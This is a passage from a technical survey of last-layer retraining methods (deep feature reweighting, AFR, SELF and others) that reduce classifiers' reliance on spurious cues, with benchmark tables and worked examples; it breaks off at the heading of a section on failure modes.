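Retraining on group-balanced data gives $w_b = 0.5$ and $w_s = 0$. The classifier is right unless the noise in $b$ outweighs the signal, so its accuracy is about 84% in every group. Average accuracy on data with the original proportions falls from about 95% to 84%.

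If $\rho$ stands for $\mathbb{E}[ay]$, and $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ for the two noise variances, the ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{w_s}{w_b} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_b^2}{1 + \sigma_s^2 - \rho^2} .$$

Balancing makes $\rho$ zero. The ratio also shrinks as the bird measure becomes less noisy, because a classifier that can already identify the bird gains little from the background.

Least squares exaggerates the failure because it penalizes scores that overshoot the target as well as scores that fall short. Logistic regression, which DFR uses, penalizes only scores that fall short. On the unbalanced data, logistic regression would give $b$ a weight of about 2 and $s$ a weight of about 2.9, and it would classify about 32% of minority examples correctly. On balanced data, it reaches the same 84% as least squares.

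The loss in average accuracy depends on how noisy the core feature is. If the noise in $b$ had a variance of 0.25, balancing would raise logistic regression's accuracy on minority examples from about 90% to 98%, while average accuracy would fall only from 99.2% to 97.7%.

Whitening removes the advantage that a weight penalty gives to high-variance features. It would not help in the least-squares example, because that fit has no penalty and rescaling the features leaves its predictions unchanged. The background gets most of the weight there because it is less noisy. Holstege and colleagues prove a related result for the maximum-margin classifier in a model with a core feature, a spurious feature and many features of pure noise. Of the linear classifiers that fit every training point, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest point. When the core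 and spurious features are equally noisy, whitening the data brings its weights on them close to the least-squares values. If both features have a noise variance of 0.01 and the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, those values are about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one. Whitening can therefore be enough when the core feature is as clean as the spurious one, but if the core feature is much noisier, the spurious one remains useful until something breaks its correlation with the label.

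### Results on the benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR with a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the text datasets. The table compares DFR with ERM and with published results for group DRO. The DFR figures are averages over five runs, and mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data. CivilComments is the WILDS version.

| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Mean: ERM | Mean: DFR | Mean: group DRO |
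|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR improved worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points over the ERM networks whose last layers it replaced. Its results varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.1 points. It did better than group DRO on Waterbirds, worse on MultiNLI, and was within a point of it on the other two datasets.

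Mean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by 4 to 5 points on the other datasets. (For CelebA, another table in the same paper lists DFR's mean as 89.6%, which would make the loss 5.7 points.) These losses are much smaller than the 11 points in the least-squares example, as one would expect if the networks' features measure the core cue more cleanly than $b$ does. They still matter to anyone whose future data will resemble the training set. On CelebA, blond men are 0.9% of the training set, so a 41-point gain for them adds only about 0.4 points to the mean, and the other groups must have lost more than 4 points on average.

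DFR also used fewer group labels than group DRO. On Waterbirds, DFR used group labels only for the 1,199 validation images, both to balance the refit and to choose $\lambda$. Group DRO also used group labels for the 4,795 training images. On CelebA, DFR used 19,867 group labels and group DRO used 182,637. ERM used no group labels.

DFR uses fewer group labels than group DRO, but on Waterbirds it has more minority examples, because the validation set it refits on contains more waterbirds on land than the training set. On CelebA, DFR has only 182 blond men, compared with 1,387 for group DRO, and on MultiNLI it has 613 examples of the smallest group, compared with 1,521. DFR did best relative to group DRO on Waterbirds, where it had more minority examples, so part of its lead there may come from the unusual validation set.

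A fairer comparison is with Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the same group labels as DFR. It uses the labelled validation set to infer groups for the training examples, then trains a network with the inferred groups. DFR did better on Waterbirds (92.9% against 89.0%) and slightly better on CivilComments (70.1% against 69.9%), but worse on CelebA (88.3% against 89.8%) and MultiNLI (74.7% against 76.6%). Overall, DFR gets similar results with a much simpler method.

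Training a whole network on a balanced subsample of the training set gave 89.1% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on CelebA and 68.9% on MultiNLI, all below DFR. This suggests that learning the features from all the data and using balanced examples only for the last layer works better, although the two methods drew their balanced examples from different sets.

### How much of the network to refit

If refitting one layer helps, refitting more layers might seem likely to help further. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by reinitializing different parts of the network and training them on the balanced validation data:

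| Part refitted | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The decline is unsurprising, since a few hundred images are far too few to train a ResNet-50 from random weights. Training the whole network from ImageNet weights on the balanced validation data alone worked better, reaching 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, but this was still about 4 points below DFR on both.

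Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with rare classes, even though they retrained on the full training set. Accuracy over all classes was 49.5% when they retrained only the classifier and between 46.3% and 48.8% when they retrained the whole network. Keeping the features fixed can therefore help even when data is less scarce.

Worst-group accuracy also varies less with the first-stage training settings after DFR than before it. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds, the ERM networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that started at 24.1% ended at 88.0%, so its poor performance came mostly from its last layer. On CelebA, four combinations gave 40.6% to 46.9% before DFR and 85.6% to 88.3% after it.

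The quality of the features still limits the result. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, up from 6.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, it reached 85.0% without pretraining.

A very strong spurious correlation in the first stage also lowers the result. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with coloured handwritten digits, in a task with five classes of two digits each and five colours. They trained small convolutional networks from random weights and varied how often the colour matched the class in training:

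| Colour matches class | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without correlation between colour and class scored 94.5%. When colour and class matched up to 95% of the time, DFR came within 3 points of this, although ERM's accuracy had fallen by more than half. At 99.5% and 100%, DFR still recovered most of the lost accuracy, but no longer all of it.

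### Computing cost and labelling cost

Most of the computation in DFR is the ordinary training run, which many users will already have done. For the Waterbirds validation set, the stored features are 1,199 × 2,048 numbers, about 10 megabytes at four bytes each, and each fit has only 2,049 parameters. DFR has one setting to tune, $\lambda$, and testing another value requires only a small logistic regression, whereas group DRO requires another full training run. Once they had stored the features, Kirichenko and colleagues could refit the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single GPU.

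Group labels are often harder to obtain than computing time, because someone has to identify the spurious cue and record it for enough examples to find the rare combinations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the smallest group determines the size of the whole balanced set. Their experiments imitate fields such as medicine where data is scarce. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest group makes up 1% of each. A balanced subsample of such a validation set would contain two images per group, or eight in all. So few examples may not represent their groups, and splitting the set in half to choose $\lambda$ would leave only one image from the smallest group in each half. Adding more classes or spurious cues divides the data into even smaller groups.

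DFR cannot be used if any group has no examples. Delzer and Bender contrast it with a method that generates altered images to fill the empty groups, which can work even when the cue and the label agree in every training image.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

For large datasets, another way to get suitable retraining data is to alter the images so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on networks trained on ImageNet, first with backgrounds and then with textures. Neither experiment required group labels.

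The background experiment used ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with 45,000 training images sorted into nine broad classes. Its Mixed-Rand version combines objects and backgrounds at random. As a baseline, Kirichenko and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to the original images. The baseline classified about 92% of objects correctly against plain black backgrounds but only 86% against mixed ones, so misleading backgrounds were causing some of its errors.

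Refitting on mixed images improved accuracy on both kinds of image, and also on objects placed in front of paintings. To measure reliance on the background more directly, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced each test image's background in turn with a different ImageNet background, a painting and five plain colours. The baseline kept its original prediction 87.5% of the time. Refitting on mixed images raised this to 92.4%, and refitting on equal numbers of mixed and original images raised it to 93.1%. The baseline's last layer had also been refitted on the same features, so the improvement came from the choice of images and not from refitting itself.

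With the combined set, accuracy on the original images fell only slightly. Some loss is expected, because the background helps identify the object in ordinary photographs.

They also report that the baseline predicted the background's class instead of the object's on 14.8% of mixed images, and that refitting on mixed images reduced this to 11.2%. But the baseline's total error rate on mixed images was only about 14%, so the count probably includes images whose background came from the object's own class. That would be roughly one image in nine, given nine classes and random backgrounds. If so, the refit removed a much larger share of the background errors than one would calculate from the two percentages.

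The second experiment concerned texture. When an image's shape suggests one class and its texture suggests another, ImageNet networks tend to classify it by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. A network's shape bias is the percentage of these images that it classifies by shape. To raise it, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, which removes the original textures by redrawing each image in a different artistic style. The table compares the refits with whole networks trained on the same images. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise.

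| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer refitted on stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer refitted on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network trained on stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network trained on both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

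Refitting on stylized images alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points but lowered accuracy by 10.9 points on ImageNet, and it also lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Refitting on both stylized and ImageNet images is a better tradeoff, since it kept most of the gain in shape bias and lost only 1.5 points on ImageNet. It raised accuracy on artistic renditions by 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 from training the whole network on both sets. On corrupted images it gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 from training the whole network.

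Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the last layer has a large effect on shape bias. They cite a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on both stylized and ordinary ImageNet, then further on ordinary ImageNet alone. Its shape bias was only 20.5%, although other tasks provided evidence that it had learned better shape features. The refits partly support their view, since changing only the last layer changed the shape bias by more than half of its original value. But a network trained entirely on stylized images reached 81.4%, while the refit on the same images reached only 34.0%. Most of that difference probably comes from the features, which a new last layer cannot change.

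## Choosing the retraining data, with and without group labels

Deep feature reweighting needs held-out examples with group labels, which most datasets lack. Anyone refitting a last layer therefore has to decide whether to hold out examples or reuse the training set, how many examples to use, how to balance them, and what to do without group labels.

### Held-out or reused examples

Reusing the training set for the refit leaves all the data available for training the network. Kirichenko and colleagues compared refitting on training data with refitting on held-out data, balancing the groups in both cases. In one variant, they trained the network without the minority groups, so the refit reused majority examples the network had seen, but the minority examples were new to it. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

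| Data for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refit (ERM) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Training set, all groups seen before | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training set, minority groups new | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The comparison is clearest on CelebA, where the validation set has only about an eighth as many blond men as the training set. Refitting on the validation set still did 7.6 points better than refitting on the training set. Keeping the blond men out of the network's training gained 8.3 points, even though the refit used the same images as before. On Waterbirds, keeping the minority images out of training made no difference, so refitting on the validation set may do better there because it has more waterbirds on land.

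Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the loss from reuse to a shift in the features. After a network has trained on a minority image, its features for that image no longer resemble its features for a new image from the same group. When they plotted the Waterbirds features along their two main directions of variation, they saw this shift for the reused minority images but not for images new to the network.

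Memorization would produce such a shift. Suppose that, besides the bird measure $b$ and the background measure $s$, the network has learned a feature $r$ that equals 1 for the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set and 0 for everything else. The score $b + 3s + 4r$ classifies all 56 correctly, since 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so a refit on those images can fit them without lowering the weight on the background. A new waterbird on land has $r = 0$, so its score is still 1 − 3 = −2 and it is misclassified.

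LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found the same without group labels. They balanced only the classes, in both training and refitting. Refitting the last layer on the training set changed worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on all four benchmarks. Refitting it on data held out from the training set raised worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on Waterbirds, 6.7 on CelebA and 17.7 on CivilComments, but lowered it by 4.4 on MultiNLI. These are the best results from four ways of splitting the data, so they somewhat overstate the benefit of refitting on held-out data.

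### How many examples

Holding out more examples for the refit leaves fewer for learning the features. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) measured this tradeoff in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, using a method that needs no group labels for the refit. When they held out between 10% and 50% of the training set, worst-group accuracy stayed between 88.8% and 90.4% on Waterbirds and between 80.9% and 84.2% on CelebA. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. They hold out 20% by default.

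The number of examples from the worst group matters more. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced retraining set and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images from each of the four groups. With all 92 images of blond men, the worst group, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. It fell to 83.7% with 46, 78.2% with 23, and 61.1% with about two, still well above ERM's 44.1%.

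Removing minority images had a larger effect on Waterbirds, where the refit reached 90.4% with the full set but 73.6%, about the same as ERM, with a quarter of the minority images. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, removing nearly all of the worst group lowered the result by only about a point. Several hundred images, with dozens from the smallest group, can therefore be enough on CelebA, but the number needed depends on the dataset.

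### A puzzle about unbalanced data

LaBonte and colleagues also asked whether someone with a fixed training set and no group labels should use all of it for ERM or hold some out to retrain the last layer. They split each training set at random, trained the network on 95% and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with classes balanced in both stages. They compared this with class-balanced ERM on the whole training set.

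| Dataset | Whole set for ERM | 95% for ERM, 5% for the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 64.4% |

LaBonte and colleagues called the gains on CelebA and CivilComments a "free lunch" because they required no extra data, labels or tuning. Waterbirds showed no gain, which is unsurprising because 5% of its training set contains only about three waterbirds on land. But a random split leaves the groups as unbalanced in the 5% as in the 95%, so in the least-squares example, refitting would just give the old weights again. They did not explain the gains.

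Hill and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse was the cause. Late in training, a network's features for training examples can converge towards their class mean. Majority examples dominate that mean, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features would mainly learn to separate the majority groups. Features of held-out examples do not collapse like this. Refitting the last layer on them by gradient descent would tend towards the maximum-margin classifier, which under some conditions has the best possible worst-group accuracy. If this were right, held-out examples would help regardless of their group balance.

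To test for collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes to the spread between class means:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, the two $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring this to zero. An exact calculation for a ResNet-50 would need about 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace from random vectors, which took about 2 MiB. The measure fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

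Hill and colleagues measured 100,352 features per image (2,048 at each of 49 positions), but the last layer of a ResNet-50 receives only the 2,048 averages over positions. Their test does not rule out that these averages collapsed further than the full set.

The evidence against the maximum-margin part of the hypothesis doesn't depend on this. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer had not converged to the maximum-margin classifier. The smallest margin among a group's held-out examples also predicted the group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53, and Hill and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

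### Varying the balance directly

They then tested the simpler explanation that the retraining data had been better balanced. They set the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in the training data and, separately, in the retraining data. They did this by discarding examples, keeping the classes equal and the total in each stage fixed so that better-balanced sets weren't also larger. They also trained the ERM baseline on the retraining examples. On Waterbirds, for instance, they compared ERM on all the data with ERM on 80% followed by a refit on the other 20%.

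Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the retraining data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it did worse when the ratio was lower. Retraining at a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM trained at that ratio, and the match was closest on CivilComments.

The correlation between the two accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments. It was weaker on MultiNLI, at 0.80, and uneven on CelebA, where the five coefficients ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. Each coefficient is computed from only a few ratios, so one low value is weak evidence against the pattern. The direction of the gains is better evidence for the pattern than the correlations, because two accuracies can be correlated even when one is always higher.

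The finding also held on the benchmarks with their usual proportions. When Hill and colleagues retrained on held-out data with the same proportions as the training data, without balancing the classes, worst-group accuracy either fell or stayed within one standard deviation of ERM's.

LaBonte and colleagues (2023) balanced classes in both stages by sampling the smaller class more often. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) showed that when a whole network is trained this way on CelebA or CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy can fall sharply. Refitting one linear layer on fixed features does not have this instability, so the "free lunch" gains were largely a recovery from a poor baseline. Refitting with balanced classes is still useful in practice, because it brought badly balanced networks up to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM.

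### Equal groups are not always best

The best group ratio was close to 1 on three of the benchmarks. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, so Hill and colleagues infer that the majority groups in that dataset should stay over-represented.

Weighting the groups equally does not always maximize worst-group accuracy. Suppose, for example, that a classifier puts a single threshold on the bird measure $b$. Landbirds are centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and waterbirds on +1 with a standard deviation of 1. If both groups count equally, the threshold with the fewest errors is about −0.17, which classifies 95.2% of landbirds correctly but only 87.9% of waterbirds. Doubling the weight on waterbirds, the noisier group, moves the threshold to −0.33, where accuracy is 90.9% in both groups.

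Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, let the data choose the weights. They hold out a part of the training set without group labels, such as 10%, and split the group-labelled validation set into a target set and a set for choosing settings. They then repeat three steps:

1. Fit the last layer to the held-out examples with their current weights.
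2. Estimate how extra weight on each example would change the loss of each group in the target set.
3. Raise the weights of examples that would lower these losses, counting the groups with high losses most, and reduce the weights of examples that would raise them.

The estimate in step 2 is the influence function

$$I_{i,g} = -\,\nabla L_g(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the last layer's weights, $L_g$ is the loss of target group $g$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that extra weight on the example would help the group. Computing $H^{-1}$ for a whole network would be far too expensive, but the last layer is small, and with a squared penalty its loss has a single minimum. Leaving $H^{-1}$ out lowered average worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks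 from 82.5% to 79.4%.

The best-performing weights were unequal both between and within groups. All the minority groups gained weight, and most majority groups lost it. This supports the point that equal groups need not be best, but the claim that MultiNLI needs more of its majority groups is Hill and colleagues' interpretation of these weights.

Compared with DFR, learned weights raised worst-group accuracy by 3.8 points on MultiNLI, made no difference on Waterbirds and lowered it by 1.3 points on CelebA. The MultiNLI gain may also be partly due to more data, since a tenth of the training set is about 20,600 sentence pairs, whereas each balanced subsample in DFR has 3,678. Equal groups remain a sensible default because they need no such search and give similar results on most of these datasets.

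The method of balancing the data matters less, at least for the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) compared subsampling with drawing examples from the small groups more often. Subsampling was 1.1 points better on CelebA and between 0.8 and 2.6 points worse on the other three datasets. Hill and colleagues also found subsampling better on CelebA, by a wider margin.

### Balancing the classes instead

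Class labels are nearly always available, so balancing classes is the simplest substitute for balancing groups. How much it helps depends on how the groups divide each class. The table shows one minority group's share of the validation set (for CivilComments, a group with low accuracy) before and after giving every class equal weight. It also shows the worst-group accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues obtained by refitting on half of the validation set with no balancing, with balanced classes and with balanced groups. They used the four-group version of CivilComments.

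| Group | Share before | Share after | No balancing | Classes | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird, land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA: blond, male | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments: toxic, identity | 6.5% | 29.1% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI: entailment, negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

The accuracies follow the groups' shares of the retraining data. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes balances the groups exactly. Most toxic comments in CivilComments mention an identity, so giving toxic comments half the total weight gives those that mention an identity more than an equal share. On CelebA, balancing the classes triples the weight of blond men, but women still make up 94% of the blond class. On MultiNLI, the classes were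 already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

Anyone can do this calculation for a suspected spurious cue, given a rough guess at how common the groups are within each class. Class balancing also needs no group labels to choose settings, because LaBonte and colleagues used the same fixed settings throughout. The network does not need class-balanced training first, since starting from ordinary ERM lowered the class-balanced results by at most 2.6 points.

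### Weighting examples the network gets wrong

An ERM network makes more errors on minority examples, at least on data it has not trained on, so its errors can stand in for group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu and colleagues, holds out 20% of the training set and gives each held-out example the weight

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and $\gamma \ge 0$ sets how strongly errors count. AFR computes these weights once and then refits the last layer with them. A penalty on the distance from the old last layer keeps the refit from sacrificing the majority groups.

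Take 95 majority examples with $\hat p = 0.95$ and 5 minority examples with $\hat p = 0.10$, and suppose the classes are equal in size, so that $\beta$ makes no difference. With $\gamma = 4$, a majority example gets $e^{-3.8} \approx 0.022$ and a minority example gets $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.670$, about 30 times as much. The minority's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.670}{5 \times 0.670 + 95 \times 0.022} \approx 61\%,$$

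up from 5%. Equal shares would need $\gamma \approx 3.5$, and at $\gamma = 8$ the minority would have 98%. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR reduces to class balancing.

A drawback of concentrating the weight is that retraining relies on fewer examples. Qiu and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i \mu_i^2$, which equals the number of examples when all weights are equal. In this example it falls from 100 to about 13 at $\gamma = 4$ and to about 5 at $\gamma = 8$.

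On Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight, fairly close to a quarter each. On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups. The network does poorly on blond women as well as blond men, and the women outnumber the men by about 16 to 1, so they get most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find any function of the predicted probabilities and the label that would balance the groups, but it also failed. When they used the true groups to balance the same held-out set, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR. The limit on CelebA is therefore how well a network's errors identify the groups, and a better weighting formula would not help much.

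AFR does not need group labels for the refit, but Qiu and colleagues used them to choose $\gamma$, the penalty and the stopping point. They also ran it with no penalty and a fixed 100 steps, which shows how much the choice of $\gamma$ matters:

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| $\gamma = 4$ | 84.4% | 72.1% |
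| $\gamma = 8$ | 84.1% | 61.0% |

Nearly every setting beats ERM, but the best value for one dataset is a poor choice for the other. Someone without any group labels could not tell which value to use.

A few group labels may be enough for AFR. On Waterbirds, it kept almost all of its gain when only about five validation images had group labels, whereas DFR did worse than ERM when fitted to those same images. One reason to discount this result is that much of the tuning may have gone into choosing the search range for $\gamma$, which was 4 to 20 on Waterbirds and 1 to 3 on CelebA. With more labels, DFR can overtake AFR, as it did on CelebA.

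AFR seems harmless when there is no known spurious cue. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered worst-class accuracy from 89.6% to 89.3%.

### Selecting examples on which two models disagree

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), also from LaBonte and colleagues (2023), selects a small retraining set instead of weighting all the examples. Its best version overall compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training. It selects the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples on which the two networks' predicted probabilities differ most, needs class labels only for those, and continues training the existing last layer on them with the classes balanced.

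Disagreement should find minority examples because moving weight between the two cues changes the score only where the cues conflict. Suppose the early copy used the score $2b + 2s$ instead of $b + 3s$. For a waterbird on water, with $b = s = 1$, both models give 4. For a waterbird on land, with $b = 1$ and $s = -1$, the early copy gives 0 and the other model gives −2. LaBonte and colleagues prove a general version of this for two models with the same features and the same total weight on the core and spurious cues.

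Selection by disagreement does not depend on which of the two models relies more on the spurious cue, but selecting the early copy's errors works only if that copy is the more biased one. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls during training, so the early copy is not the more biased one. Selection by disagreement reached 79.1% there, compared with 65.8% for selecting the early copy's errors and 62.7% for selecting the finished network's errors.

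Group balance does not fully explain SELF's results. On CelebA, only 2% of the examples selected by disagreement were blond men, yet worst-group accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 73.7% from class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. Even randomly chosen examples gave 80.2%, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Part of the gain may come from SELF starting from the old last layer and taking a limited number of steps, and from LaBonte and colleagues using group labels to choose the learning rate, the size of the selected set and the early copy of the model.

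The next table compares the methods by their use of group labels and by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels for the refit | Group labels for settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | yes | yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Learned weights (Qiao and colleagues) | yes, in the target set | yes | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| SELF (disagreement) | no | yes | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
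| AFR | no | yes | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| Class balancing | no | no | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |

SELF and class balancing have an advantage in the Waterbirds column because they refit on the validation set, which is unusually balanced. AFR refits on a fifth of the training set, a sample with about 11 images of waterbirds on land, so its 90.4% is more impressive. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF also worked when they chose its settings using group labels on 1% of the data, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

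*GradTune* (2025) doesn't use group labels, even to choose its settings. It trains the last layer further on held-out examples with large gradients, and reports results competitive with existing methods on four benchmarks. Ignoring the bias, the gradient of a two-class logistic layer on one example has norm $(1 - \hat p)\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert$. If GradTune uses the last layer's gradient, its selection is close to AFR's weighting, apart from the factor $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert$, and it should have similar trouble with CelebA.

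Group-labelled validation data can also help choose which version of a network to keep. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) save several versions during training, fit a group-balanced last layer to each, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy after the refit. Choosing before the refit would penalize a version for faults in its old last layer that the refit removes.

Wang and colleagues use no group labels in their training stage. They measure how much closer each example's features are to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class, split the training set in half by this measure, and train a classifier to work on both halves. Average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. They took the earlier figures from papers with different training protocols, so the size of the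 lead is uncertain.

### Wrong labels

Methods that rely on a network's errors can all mistake mislabelled images for minority examples, because a good network gives an incorrect label a low probability. This can happen, for example, when someone has labelled a landbird on land as a waterbird.

In the AFR example, suppose 5 of the 95 majority examples have the wrong label, and the network gives each wrong label a probability of 0.05. Each mislabeled example then gets a weight of $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$, more than a minority example gets. Together they make up 43% of the total weight, and the minority's share drops from 61% to 35%.

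*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure for the version of SELF that selects misclassified examples and for a related method, RAD. In data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, flipping 10% of the labels would produce about 456 mislabelled majority images, nearly twice the 240 images in the minority groups. SELF makes the problem worse by keeping the misclassified examples with the highest loss, which are the most likely to be mislabelled.

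Training the network with a loss that resists label noise does not solve the problem, because the network's correct predictions still differ from the wrong labels. The CivilComments results of LaBonte and colleagues may show a similar effect without any added noise. The refitted layer's predictions matched the labels of only 0.4% of the examples selected by error, compared with 58% of those selected by disagreement.

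Stromberg and colleagues propose cleaning the labels before selecting retraining data, by replacing each example's label with the majority vote of its nearest neighbours in feature space. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and all 15 neighbours truly belong to the example's class, the vote is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. More noise requires more neighbours. They report that adding this step to SELF and RAD gave the best worst-group accuracy over a wide range of noise levels, when the data held out from retraining had clean labels.

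The assumption about neighbours is the weak point. The network confuses waterbirds on land with landbirds, so a correctly labelled waterbird on land may lie among landbirds in feature space. The vote would then remove a correct label that the refit needs.

Qiao and colleagues give an example more weight only if it lowers the loss on the target set, which has clean labels, rather than relying on errors. When they flipped up to 40% of the labels in the held-out training data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority images received weights close to zero. A small labelling budget is therefore better spent on a small, carefully checked set than spread over all the data.

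Errors in the group labels can also fill much of the smallest group with majority images. Suppose 5% of the backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set had the wrong label. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would then be labeled as waterbirds on land, alongside 53 of the 56 real ones. Half of the smallest group would be mislabeled, so both upweighting and subsampling would give half of that group's share to majority images.

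In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) show, in theory and in experiments, that errors in the group labels harm both kinds of balancing. They propose RAD, which does not use the recorded group labels. It fits a last layer with a strong L1 penalty, treats the examples this layer gets wrong as the minority, and upweights them in a second fit. On several public datasets, RAD outperformed the leading methods that rely on group labels once 5% of those labels were wrong.

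## How last-layer retraining fails and how to notice

Last-layer retraining can fail even when the retraining set has clean labels and equal groups. The new layer may still use the spurious cue, the frozen features may lack the core cue, or the data may contain another spurious cue that nobody balanced. Measurement errors can hide any of these problems.

### The new layer still uses the spurious cue

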